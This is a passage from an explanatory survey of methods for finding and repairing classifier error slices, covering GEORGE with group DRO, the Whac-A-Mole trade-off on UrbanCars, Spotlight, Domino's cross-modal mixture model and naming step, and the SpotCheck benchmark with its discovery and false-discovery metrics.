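
1. Train a network on the coarse labels by average-loss training, and record the output of its final hidden layer for every example.
2. Reduce that output to one or two numbers per example. One option is UMAP, a technique that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The other is the "loss component", the example's position along the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary.
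3. Within each class, fit Gaussian mixtures with two to ten clusters and keep the number of clusters with the highest average silhouette score.
4. Split every cluster into five. Keep a piece as a separate cluster if it has a higher silhouette score than the same points had before the split and is not extremely small.
5. Train a new network to minimise the mean loss on whichever cluster has the highest mean loss.

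The silhouette score measures how well a point fits its cluster. If *a* is the point's mean distance to the other members of its cluster and *b* is its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, the score is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*). It is close to 1 for a point in a compact, isolated cluster and negative for a point that is closer to another cluster than to its own.

Step 4 exists because ordinary clustering often missed small groups, even well-separated ones, and the model often did badly on those groups. Simply asking for more clusters can lower accuracy, because the clusters break into meaningless fragments. On a set of handwritten digits, worst-subclass accuracy rose from 95.0% with two clusters per class to 96.3% with five, then fell to 90.8% with 100. GEORGE skips step 4 when it uses the loss component, because splitting points along a single line produced odd intervals.

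Step 5 uses the version of group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020. Group DRO minimises the highest mean loss of any cluster instead of the mean loss over all examples, so a cluster of 50 examples can matter as much as one of 5,000. GEORGE also assigns validation data to the same clusters and keeps the model from the stage of training with the highest accuracy on its worst cluster. The whole procedure takes two to three times as long as ordinary training.

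Sohoni and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure can match training with true subclass labels. Let *R*(*f*) be the loss of classifier *f* on its worst subclass, *f̂* the classifier that the procedure returns, and *n* the number of training examples. Their Theorem 1 states that, with high probability,

*R*(*f̂*) − min *R*(*f*) ≤ Õ(1/√*n*)

The minimum is over all classifiers of the chosen type, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Apart from those factors, four times as much data halves the bound, which is the same rate as with known labels.

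The theorem assumes that each subclass follows a distinct Gaussian distribution in some feature space and that the procedure has access to that space. The classifier's parameters must be bounded, and both the loss and the classifier must be Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in input cannot cause a disproportionate change in output. The proof also relies on an algorithm that must be given the number of subclasses and that assigns examples to them by probability.

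The experiments depart from these conditions. GEORGE estimates the number of clusters, places each example in exactly one, and works with a real network's features, which may not be Gaussian. The hidden constants also make the guarantee weakest for the rare subclasses that the method is meant to help. One step in the proof multiplies the error in the estimated distributions by 3*M*/π, where *M* is the largest possible loss and π is the estimated share of the smallest subclass. If that share is 1%, the factor is 300*M*.

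### Results on four datasets

Besides Waterbirds, the researchers used CelebA, U-MNIST and ISIC. The CelebA task was to separate blond from non-blond people, and only 6% of the blond faces were male. The U-MNIST task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five, with 95% of the eights removed from the data. ISIC contains images of benign and malignant skin lesions. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, except for ISIC, where it gives the AUC for two benign subclasses. The Waterbirds figure for true labels comes from Garg and colleagues.

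| Dataset | Average-loss training | GEORGE | Group DRO with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| ISIC, no coloured patch | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |
| ISIC, needed a biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

GEORGE closed about 47% of the gap between ordinary training and training with true labels on Waterbirds, and 27% on CelebA. It lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA. The gains of up to 22 points reported in the paper's abstract come from a different Waterbirds test, in which GEORGE reached 83.3%, compared with 60.7% for ordinary training. In that test, the researchers used a validation set to choose when to stop training, and birds on the wrong background were much more common in it than in the training data. A developer who sets aside a random part of the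 training data would not have such a validation set.

The clusters often matched the true subclasses poorly. In the next table, precision is the share of a cluster's members that belong to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that the cluster contains.

| Subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST: eights | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Waterbirds: water birds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
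| Waterbirds: land birds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| CelebA: blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| CelebA: blond men, with other embeddings | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |

At a precision of 0.14, about six out of seven images in the CelebA cluster do not show blond men. Such a cluster can still help the second classifier. Water birds on land, for example, are nearly four times as common in their cluster as in their class, so training that concentrates on the cluster gives them more weight. The CelebA cluster would be less useful to a person looking for a pattern, because ten random images from it would include only one or two blond men. Eyuboglu and colleagues later compared how precisely GEORGE and their own method, Domino, recover slices.

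Precision was low on both Waterbirds and CelebA, where GEORGE clustered only the loss component. Sohoni and colleagues concede that clustering this component alone nearly amounts to "just picking the examples that the original network got wrong". Discovering coherent groups therefore contributed little to the gains of about 13 points on these two datasets.

It is doubtful that the clusters helped on CelebA. According to the paper's appendix, GEORGE did poorly there even compared with group DRO baselines that used the two superclasses or random groups instead of clusters. This seems to conflict with the main text's claim that GEORGE outperforms such baselines. GEORGE's final network was also trained with different settings from the average-loss network it was compared with, including much stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights small). Some of the 13-point gain probably came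 from these settings and the change of objective.

Clustering CelebA images by the output of BiT, an existing network trained on a huge general collection of photographs, raised worst-group accuracy substantially, to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% achieved with true subclass labels. But BiT did worse than the classifier's own features on the other three datasets, and on the digits it never put the eights in their own cluster. The silhouette score was lower for BiT on every dataset, including CelebA, so a user without subclass labels would have had no way of knowing that BiT was the right choice for CelebA.

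The clusters also help detect poor subclass performance before any retraining. The ordinary Waterbirds model had an accuracy of 97.3% overall, 76.8% on the worst cluster and 63.3% on the worst true subclass, so the worst cluster revealed the problem but understated it. On U-MNIST, accuracy was slightly lower on the worst cluster than on the worst labelled subclass, because GEORGE had found sevens with a bar through the stem, a group that the digit labels did not distinguish. Accuracy on these sevens was below 90%.

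### Coloured patches on skin lesions

The ISIC result comes closest to a discovery a hospital could use. The classifier had an AUC of 0.957 for separating malignant from benign lesions. GEORGE's clustering of the benign images separated those with a brightly coloured patch from the rest in more than 99% of cases. The patches were unrelated to the lesions. All the patched images came from one repository, compiled for a study of moles in children, and made up about half of the benign class.

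The patches made benign images very easy to recognise, which inflated the score. The AUC was 0.922 without the patched images. If 52% of the benign test images had patches, an estimate based on the training data, the AUC for patched images must have been about 0.99.

In 70% of runs, GEORGE split the unpatched images further. In one cluster, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with less than 7% in each of the others. GEORGE had no information about how the lesions were diagnosed. The AUC was 0.875 on the lesions that had needed a biopsy, which are the benign lesions that doctors also found hardest to diagnose.

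Sohoni and colleagues warn that a hospital choosing a threshold from the overall results would get much lower sensitivity than it intended on the difficult lesions. Their figures do not quite show this, because the subclasses contain only benign lesions. The figures directly imply that more of the difficult benign lesions would score above a typical cancer and cause false alarms. Missed cancers could also be a problem, but measuring that would require dividing the malignant images in the same way.

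Retraining did not improve the skin model, although its clusters were much more accurate than those for Waterbirds or CelebA. Even group DRO with the true patch labels did not noticeably reduce the training loss on unpatched images, so the researchers suspect that these images are inherently harder to classify. Since retraining did improve the Waterbirds model despite its imprecise clusters, more accurate clusters do not always lead to a greater improvement.

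It is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) points out that a network that stops relying on a spurious correlate may score worse on an ordinary test set, where the correlate still helps. It therefore built training and test sets with opposite correlations, so that a network relying on image artefacts would do badly on the test set.

### How well repair has worked since

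Several later methods have much higher worst-group accuracy than GEORGE. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, gives extra weight to the examples it gets wrong, and trains again. In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, JTT's worst-group accuracy is 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. But JTT uses subgroup labels on the validation set to choose its settings, and GEORGE uses none. When Sohoni and colleagues let GEORGE use such labels to decide when to stop training, it reached 83.8% on Waterbirds, close to JTT's result, but only 54.9% on CelebA. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) presents a method that also infers the training groups but relies on labelled groups for validation.

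*ExMap* (2024), which also needs no group labels, improved on GEORGE by clustering heat maps of what influenced each prediction instead of the raw features. The comparisons on medical images in *Beyond Metadata* (2026) include ExMap and a version of group DRO that uses discovered groups.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested GEORGE on tabular data, with the number of clusters fixed at two, four, six or eight per class. In one set of tests with k-means, GEORGE's two accuracy measures varied by 15 and 20 points across these settings. The paper's own method did better at every setting and varied less. Fixing the number of clusters removes GEORGE's automatic search, but the result suggests that GEORGE's accuracy depends a good deal on that search.

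*Change is Hard* compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, using more than 10,000 trained models, and found that the algorithms improved performance only for some kinds of subgroup problem. Improving worst-group accuracy could also worsen other important measures. Choosing models by their accuracy on the worst-performing labelled class worked surprisingly well, even without subgroup labels.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested repair methods with little data and very strong spurious correlations. An automatic tool that clusters heat maps labeled the groups poorly when the imbalance was severe. The validation sets also contained too few minority examples for the researchers to choose reliably between models.

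GEORGE can also treat bad data as a neglected subclass. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) added deliberately corrupted examples to training sets and found that the smallest cluster contained both these and the rare examples, so retraining gave both more weight. Sohoni and colleagues had found a similar limit with accidental errors. With a small change, GEORGE could handle wrong labels as long as each class had fewer of them than the smallest subclass had members. In Waterbirds, the smallest subclass is only 1% of the data.

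A successfully repaired model may still perform poorly if the make-up of the minority group changes after training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested such changes, for instance by altering the mix of bird species within the group, and the performance of one leading method fell by about 35%.

### Repairing one slice can damage another

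A model may rely on several spurious correlates at once, and training it to ignore one can make it rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tested this with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which a network has to tell city cars from country cars. Each picture has a background, such as an alley or a forest road, and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other.

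The researchers trained one network to minimize average loss and another with group DRO, using labels for the background but not for the object. The table shows accuracy on the usual mix of pictures and on pictures that break one or both patterns.

| Test pictures | Average-loss training | Group DRO with background labels |
|---|---|---|
| Usual mix | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Only the background is unusual | 83.2% | 91.8% |
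| Only the object is unusual | 86.5% | 69.1% |
| Both are unusual | 29.3% | 39.5% |

The repair made the network much less dependent on the background, but the accuracy lost when only the object was unusual grew from 11.3 to 26.9 points. Using labels for the object instead made the network less dependent on the object, but the accuracy lost when only the background was unusual grew from 15.4 to 31.4 points. This is probably because the object still matches the car in 95% of the pictures with an unusual background. Giving those pictures more weight makes the background less useful to the network but leaves the object as useful as before.

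Worst-group accuracy would not have revealed the damage, since it rose from 29.3% to 39.5%. It rose because the worst group was still the pictures in which both features were unusual. Those make up 0.25% of the training set, compared with 4.75% for pictures in which only the object was unusual.

Methods that infer the groups had the same problem. When JTT took its errors from a network trained for one pass through the data, the background gap shrank from 15.3 to 8.1 points, but the object gap grew from 11.2 to 13.3. With two passes, the object gap shrank to 5.3 and the background gap grew to 23.3. Li and colleagues explain that the network learns to use the background first and the object slightly later, so its errors at any point in training reveal mainly one of the two. They did not test GEORGE, but its loss component also selects examples by the size of one network's errors, so it could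 well have the same weakness.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) use this experiment in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* to warn that developers who fix the error slice they know about may worsen one they have not found. Something similar happens in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites cases in which developers corrected a preference for long answers so aggressively that the models came to prefer short ones and became worse at judging correctness.

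Some methods avoid this trade-off. With labels for both the background and the object, group DRO reduced both gaps on UrbanCars, to 10.9 and 3.6 points. Li and colleagues' method reduced them to 2.1 and 2.7 points without labels for individual pictures. It trains on pictures with swapped backgrounds and objects, so its users must already know which features to swap. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) attributes the trade-off to inaccurate groups, because earlier methods find too few of the minority examples and have to weight them so heavily that any other pattern among them grows stronger. Its method, SPARE, identifies the minority groups more accurately, and on UrbanCars it reduced reliance on one feature without increasing reliance on the other.

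## Domino: clustering images by content and by error

GEORGE divides each class into clusters and then checks which cluster has the highest loss. It can miss an error slice that is spread over several clusters or lies inside a large cluster of mostly correct predictions. Two later methods, Spotlight (d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) and Domino (2022), use the model's mistakes during the search. Domino came from a Stanford group that included two of GEORGE's authors. It also suggests a name for each slice, and the group tested it on more than a thousand models whose error slices they already knew.

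### Spotlight

Spotlight looks for one bad region at a time. It places a soft-edged ball in the space of the model's final-hidden-layer embeddings, then moves and resizes the ball to make the mean loss inside it as high as possible. An example with embedding *x*ᵢ gets the weight

*k*ᵢ = max(1 − τ‖*x*ᵢ − μ‖², 0)

where μ is the centre of the ball and τ controls its size. The weight is 1 at the centre, 0.75 halfway to the edge, and 0 outside. If *ℓ*ᵢ is the loss on example *i*, the search maximises

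Σ *k*ᵢ*ℓ*ᵢ / Σ *k*ᵢ, subject to Σ *k*ᵢ ≥ *S*

Without the minimum total weight *S*, the ball could shrink onto the single worst example. No weight exceeds 1, so if *S* is 2% of the dataset, the ball must contain at least 2% of the examples. d'Eon and colleagues tried spotlight sizes from 0.1% to 10%. They found that the smallest were too selective to show a common theme and the largest included too many examples. They settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. At either size, a slice that makes up 1% of the data can never fill a spotlight.

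The search starts with a ball that covers the whole dataset and shrinks it over 5,000 steps, which takes less than a minute on one graphics processor. To find another region, the program reduces each example's loss in proportion to its weight in the first spotlight and searches again.

This method gave much clearer results for the gender classifier, whose worst individual errors had shown no single pattern. The five spotlights contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. GEORGE sorted the same photographs into six clusters, but the images in the three worst clusters had little in common beyond their label.

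On Amazon product reviews, the first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which a model trained on English sentences consistently classified as negative. This was hard to see from reading the top reviews, so the researchers had to count which words were unusually frequent. One of GEORGE's clusters also contained many Spanish reviews, but only positive ones, because GEORGE clusters each class separately.

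A spotlight can cover several classes at once, which is not always an advantage. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the spotlights contained people at work, tools, green plants, people posing with food, and dogs. A photograph of someone at work could reasonably be labeled for the person, the task or an object, so ambiguous labels may explain part of the high loss. On chest X-rays, Spotlight picked out images marked with the letter "R" and images with very high contrast, but both were also easy to notice among the highest-loss images. The researchers lacked the radiology training to interpret the rest.

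d'Eon and colleagues also compared the spotlights with the clusters of an ordinary Gaussian mixture. On three of four datasets, the first spotlight had a higher mean loss than any cluster. This is fairly weak evidence, since Spotlight maximises that very quantity and the comparison does not measure coherence.

Domino changes two features of Spotlight's design that limit what it can find. First, a confident false alarm and a confident miss have the same loss, so one spotlight can mix the two. Second, Spotlight relies on the audited model's own embedding. According to the Spotlight paper, a Waterbirds model that recognises backgrounds would represent mostly backgrounds, and a spotlight in that space could hardly separate the kinds of bird.

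### Images and text in one space

Domino first embeds the images with a separate model, usually CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other images' captions. Captions tend to mention what people notice in a picture, so Eyuboglu and colleagues expected images that share a nameable feature to lie close together in this space. Because phrases are embedded in the same space, Domino can later name a group of images by comparing phrases with it directly.

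Domino gets its embedding from a separate model, so it needs only predictions from the model being examined. An outside auditor could use it on a commercial model without access to the model's internals.

CLIP probably represents X-rays poorly, so the researchers trained their own version on 89,651 chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. They trained another on 6,254 electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity, paired with neurologists' reports. The method assumes that these reports mention the features that might define a slice. If radiologists rarely mentioned chest drains, training on their reports would do little to separate X-rays with drains from those without.

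### A mixture model that includes the errors

The second step is to cluster the embeddings together with the labels and the model's predictions. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding each example's loss to its embedding and running an ordinary clustering algorithm often missed the error slices, probably because the loss was one number among hundreds and had little effect.

Domino instead extends the Gaussian mixture. Each slice *s* has a share of the data, a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings, a distribution of true labels and a distribution of predictions. For an example with embedding *z*ᵢ, true label *y*ᵢ and predicted label *ŷ*ᵢ, Domino chooses the slices to maximise

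Σᵢ log Σₛ P(*s*) · P(*z*ᵢ | *s*) · P(*y*ᵢ | *s*)^γ · P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *s*)^γ

The weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. The product assumes that the embedding, label and prediction are independent within a slice. The expectation-maximisation algorithm fits the model by repeatedly computing the probability that each example belongs to each slice, then using those probabilities to re-estimate every slice's centre, spread and frequencies.

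Suppose a classifier misses a positive case, and the image lies at a point where slice A is four times as dense as slice B. The slices are equally common and have the same mix of true labels, so those terms cancel. The model predicts "positive" for 90% of the images in A but only 10% of those in B. The prediction for this image was "negative", which has a probability of 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B. The odds of A against B are therefore

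4 × 0.1^γ : 1 × 0.9^γ

At γ = 0, the prediction has no effect, and the image belongs to A with a probability of 80%. At γ = 1, the odds of A to B are 0.4 to 0.9, so the image belongs to B with a probability of 69%. The image looks more like those in A, but the model's mistake makes it more likely to belong to B, whose images the model tends to call negative.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 in their experiments, which multiplies the odds in favour of B by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The image's content can still offset this, because Domino usually compresses an embedding to 128 numbers and the density of a slice is the product of 128 separate densities. If the image fitted A 19% better than B on each of them, these advantages would also multiply to about 3.5 billion and cancel the effect of the prediction. At γ = 1, a 1.7% better fit on each would be enough, so a small γ gives the errors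 very little influence in a real embedding.

There is no standard value for γ. A large γ favours slices with many errors, possibly at the expense of coherence, while a small one favours coherent slices that may contain no failure. The default in the released software is 1, according to the documentation page Domino's *Slice*, but Domino's developers use 20 and 40 in their demonstrations. They advise users to lower γ when the slices seem incoherent and raise it when the model does not underperform on them. Users who follow this advice may try many settings and keep the most convincing slices, which makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a real one.

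Domino starts its slices from the confusion matrix, a table that sorts examples by true and predicted label, because starting from k-means clusters of the embeddings gave slices that mixed correct and incorrect predictions. For a yes-or-no task, the table has four cells: correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Each initial slice consists almost entirely of examples from one cell, and the fitting then adjusts it.

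In the experiments, Domino fitted 25 slices and kept those where the distributions of labels and predictions differed most, measured by the sum over classes of |P(*ŷ* | *s*) − P(*y* | *s*)|. Suppose 90% of the images in both A and B are truly positive, and the model predicts positive for 90% of A but only 10% of B. A scores 0 and B scores 1.6, so Domino would return B. False positives and false negatives can cancel out in this measure, so a slice that was half positive and half negative would score 0 even if the model were wrong on every image. Initializing the slices from the confusion matrix makes this less likely, because it encourages Domino to separate the false positives from the false negatives.

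### Naming a slice

Finally, Domino finds a phrase that describes each slice. It averages the embeddings of the slice's members, giving more weight to those more likely to belong to the slice, and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. It then takes the dot product of the result with each candidate phrase's embedding and returns the phrase with the highest value.

The subtraction removes what the slice shares with the rest of its class. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for how much a picture resembles a car and one for how much it resembles an interior. A slice of car interiors is centred at (0.9, 0.4), and the class of all cars at (0.9, 0.1). The word "car" is at (1, 0) and "dashboard" at (0.5, 0.8). Without the subtraction, "car" scores 0.90 and "dashboard" 0.77, so Domino would describe a group of failures among cars as "car". The subtraction leaves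 (0, 0.3), for which "car" scores 0 and "dashboard" 0.24.

Domino can only choose from the phrases it is given. For ImageNet, the researchers inserted each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of". For CelebA, they wrote about thirty templates, had a language model fill in the blanks, and kept the 10,000 most natural results. For X-rays and EEGs, they used passages from doctors' reports.

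*An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the whole procedure on a widely used ImageNet classifier, used as a car detector. The classifier had an AUC of 0.9977 on 50,000 images and made 155 errors at the usual threshold. Looking through all 155 revealed several mislabeled pictures of cars but no clear pattern of failure. Domino returned a slice of 15 images, mostly missed cars, with descriptions suggesting photographs taken from inside a car. Other slices contained off-road driving, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles, and one had no apparent theme.

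How much such a slice matters depends on what the model is used for. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a shorter introduction by the same team, notes that a self-driving car company may not care about missed car interiors, while a sports broadcaster would care a great deal about missed racing cars.

### A benchmark of 1,235 known failures

Estimating how many slices a method misses takes more than a few convincing examples, so Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings. Each consists of a dataset, a model trained on it, and labels for a slice on which the model does badly. Domino receives the data and the model's predictions but not the slice labels.

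| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy-label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CelebA and ImageNet) | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

To make a rare slice, the researchers removed examples of one subclass until it made up between 1% and 10% of its class. For a noisy-label slice, they gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of a subclass. For a correlation slice, they selected examples so that the label and another attribute had a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8. If the label and the attribute are each present in half the examples, a correlation of 0.2 means that they agree in 60% of examples, and 0.8 means 90%. The error slice consists of the examples where they disagree.

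These changes do not always harm the model, so the researchers kept a setting only if accuracy was more than ten points lower inside the slice than outside it. The benchmark therefore covers fairly large failures.

In one demonstration, Eyuboglu and colleagues selected 30,000 CelebA pictures in which neckties and eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.8, then trained a necktie detector on the training portion. The detector correctly classified 99.1% of the people without a necktie, but only about half of those who also wore glasses. (They report 51.9%, but their published code seems to compute this group's false-positive rate, which would make the accuracy 48.1%.) The ten highest-ranked pictures in one of Domino's slices all showed someone with glasses and no necktie, so the slice's precision-at-10 was 100%.

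Trained models may also fail on coherent slices that nobody planted, and a method that finds one of these gets no credit, even though the finding is correct. The researchers therefore also simulated models by drawing predictions at random. For photographs, a simulated model is right 40% of the time inside the planted slice and 75% of the time outside it. For medical data, the figures are 40% and 80%. Errors outside the slice are random, so there should be no other slice to find.

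Simulation solves the scoring problem but makes the search easier. Simulated models have an accuracy gap of 35 or 40 points, while a trained model qualifies with a gap just above ten. The simulated models' other mistakes are also random, unlike a real model's. Partly for these reasons, Domino usually scored higher on simulated models than on trained ones. Plumb and colleagues later tested Domino on errors planted in a different way.

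### How many slices Domino found

Domino found 36% of the true slices in the 1,235 settings with trained models, and no earlier method found more than 23%. However, Eyuboglu and colleagues never give a value for β, the precision that a discovered slice must exceed to count as found. The closest figure they give is a precision of 0.8 among the top 25 images, which they required when choosing some of their illustrations. dcbench's *Tasks*, the documentation for the released benchmark, lists the predictions, embeddings and slice labels in each problem but no threshold. If precision-at-10 had to exceed 0.5, a slice would need six correct images out of ten, and if it had to exceed 0.8, nine. Without the threshold, it is hard to compare the 36% with discovery rates from other studies.

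Each method finds its slices on one set of images and then applies them to a separate test set for scoring, so a slice that only fits chance patterns in the first set should score poorly. However, the scoring does not penalize a method for producing other, meaningless slices, because it counts only the discovered slice that best matches the true one. A user would have to examine all the slices without knowing which one was real.

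Rare slices were generally harder to find than the other types. Slices were also harder to find when the planted effect was weak, for example when the correlation was low.

### Whether the text-aligned embeddings helped

The researchers tested the embedding and the clustering separately. With the clustering fixed, the text-aligned embeddings gave the best results on simulated models. The table shows mean precision-at-10.

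| Data | Text-aligned embedding | Ordinary embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.570 | about 0.48 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.765 | 0.695 |
| EEG recordings | 0.697 | 0.532 |

The ordinary embedding for photographs and X-rays comes from BiT, the general image network that greatly improved GEORGE's result on CelebA. For comparison, an untrained network with random weights scored about 0.34 on photographs.

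CLIP's advantage over BiT on photographs disappeared when Eyuboglu and colleagues tested trained models. In their short introduction for Stanford AI Lab, they omit this result and say simply that text-aligned embeddings do better by at least nine points. Text-aligned embeddings did better on EEG recordings with trained models too, but photographs make up most of the benchmark, and trained models are the more realistic test. CLIP is still useful for naming slices of photographs, because BiT cannot embed text.

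A separate embedding did help. On photographs with trained models, both CLIP and BiT scored nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own final hidden layer, the usual choice in earlier methods. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, and on chest X-rays the classifier's own embedding was competitive for them. A model that relies on eyeglasses to detect neckties has to represent eyeglasses, so its own embedding should help to find the failure. The model is less likely to represent a rare subclass that it has never learned to recognise.

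### The confusion-matrix baseline

To test the clustering step, Eyuboglu and colleagues gave the same text-aligned embeddings to Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight and Multiaccuracy, which fits a simple function to predict the model's errors from the embedding. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's mean precision-at-10 was 0.639, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best.

Another baseline doesn't use the embeddings. It sorts the examples by confusion matrix cell and returns each cell as a slice. It beat Domino on correlation slices in photographs and also performed well on those in the medical data.

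When a model relies heavily on a spurious correlate, most of its errors already belong to the slice, as in the Waterbirds calculation by Garg and colleagues. Separating the false alarms from the misses then gives a group that comes mostly from the slice, which makes the result less surprising. A rare slice may contribute only a small part of the false alarms or misses, in which case sorting by type of error does not isolate it.

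Correlation slices make up 57% of the benchmark, so a developer who suspects a strong spurious correlate could reasonably start by looking at false alarms and misses separately. Eyuboglu and colleagues do not state how many of the 1,235 slices the baseline found in total. That number would help show how much of Domino's 36% depends on the more elaborate method.

### How often the name was right

For the photographs, the researchers checked whether Domino's highest-ranked phrases included the name of the true slice or a dictionary synonym.

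| Type of slice | Name ranked first | Name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy-label | 39.0% | 48.7% |

Random choice among about 10,000 candidate phrases would almost never put the right name first. Across all settings, the right name came first about 39% of the time. The paper's abstract gives 35%, which matches the result for rare slices, and does not mention that the test covered only photographs.

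Domino can name a slice correctly without isolating the right images. When choosing examples to illustrate, Eyuboglu and colleagues counted the correlation settings where the true name was among the top five phrases and at least 21 of the top 25 images belonged to the true slice. Of the 520 settings, 45 (9%) met both criteria, although the true name ranked first in 41%. One likely reason is that Domino can name a slice of people with eyeglasses "eyeglasses" even if many of them also wear neckties and so do not belong to the error slice. The name would be right, but the images would give a poor estimate of how badly the model does when the attribute and the label disagree.

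In the opposite case, the images are right but the name is wrong or too vague, so the user has to work out what the images share, as with Spotlight. Eyuboglu and colleagues left the question of whether people can act on the descriptions to future research, and Johnson and colleagues later studied it with human participants.

### The risk of false security

Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that Domino could give its users "a false sense of security" when their models fail on slices it has not found. They recommend using it alongside ordinary tests on representative, accurately labelled data. d'Eon and colleagues give a similar warning about Spotlight, which can reveal a systematic error but cannot prove that a model has none.

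With a discovery rate of 36%, a clean result offers little reassurance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has an error slice like those in the benchmark, and that Domino never reports a false one. If Domino finds nothing, the chance that the model has such a slice falls only to 39%. In practice, Domino always returns as many slices as the user requests, so a clean result means that someone looked at them and saw no problem.

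Eyuboglu and colleagues ask whether biases in CLIP, which learned from images and text on the web, make Domino less likely to identify failures on under-represented groups. If CLIP does not separate such a group from other people, Domino will have difficulty finding it, no matter how badly the audited model performs on it.

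## Testing discovery methods on errors planted in advance

Domino's discovery rate of 36% counts only planted slices, although the trained models may also have failed on others. A tester needs a complete list of a model's error slices to count misses and false alarms properly, and Eyuboglu and colleagues had such a list only for their simulated models.

A user who examines only the returned slices can still draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the images that contain a square and a blue circle. A discovery method could return just the other 10%, which would form a coherent slice with an accuracy of 0%. The user would then wrongly conclude that the model always fails on images with a square and a blue circle.

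In *Evaluating Systemic Error Detection Methods using Synthetic Images* (2022), Plumb, Johnson and colleagues built SpotCheck, a benchmark of artificial images for which they know every planted failure. They extended the work in 2023 with tests on photographs.

### Planting the errors

SpotCheck generates pictures of simple shapes and trains a network to tell whether each picture contains a square. Some pictures also contain rectangles, circles or text. In each dataset, six to eight features vary between pictures, such as whether the background is speckled, whether there is a circle, and whether the square is blue or orange. Each takes one of two values with equal probability. The shapes and text appear at random positions, and all other features stay fixed.

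An error slice is a combination of five to seven features, for example a speckled background, an orange striped square and some text. SpotCheck gives every training image in the slice the wrong label, so the network learns to answer "no square" for that combination. The test images have correct labels. Each network has one to three planted slices, and in the researchers' checks this training always produced the intended failures. Because the pictures vary in so few ways and all the other labels are right, Plumb and colleagues treat the planted slices as a complete list of the network's error slices.

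Two different lists of slices can describe the same errors, which would make the scoring unfair. Suppose a model fails whenever a picture contains a circle or has a grey background. Its error slices could be "circle" and "grey background without a circle", or "grey background" and "circle on a white background". A method that returned the second list would get no credit if it were scored against the first. SpotCheck prevents this by requiring any two slices in the same model to have opposite values on at least two features.

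### Counting misses and false alarms

Let *D* be the set of images in a slice that a method returns, and *T* the set in a true error slice. Slice precision is the share of the returned slice that lies in the true one:

precision = |*D* ∩ *T*| / |*D*|

A returned slice belongs to *T* if its precision exceeds 0.8. Slice recall is the share of *T* that the returned slices belonging to it together cover. The method has discovered *T* if recall exceeds 0.8. The discovery rate is the share of true slices that a method discovers, and the false discovery rate is the share of its returned slices that belong to no true slice.

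Suppose a model has two error slices, A with 100 images and B with 50, and a method returns four slices that do not overlap.

| Returned slice | Images | From A | From B | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 57 | 0 | 0.95 for A |
| Second | 50 | 0 | 30 | 0.60 for B |
| Third | 40 | 34 | 0 | 0.85 for A |
| Fourth | 20 | 0 | 18 | 0.90 for B |

The first and third slices belong to A and together contain 91 of its 100 images, so the method has discovered A. Only the fourth belongs to B, and it contains 18 of B's 50 images, a recall of 0.36, so the method has not discovered B. The discovery rate is therefore 50%. Plumb and colleagues calculate the false discovery rate over only the top-ranked slices needed to reach that discovery rate. Here those are the first three, of which only the second belongs to neither A nor B, so the false discovery rate is one in three.

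This rule avoids penalising a method for surplus slices at the bottom of its list when the testers ask for too many. But a user who looks through the whole list may find a higher share of meaningless slices than the reported rate. The researchers also leave out every case in which a method discovers nothing.

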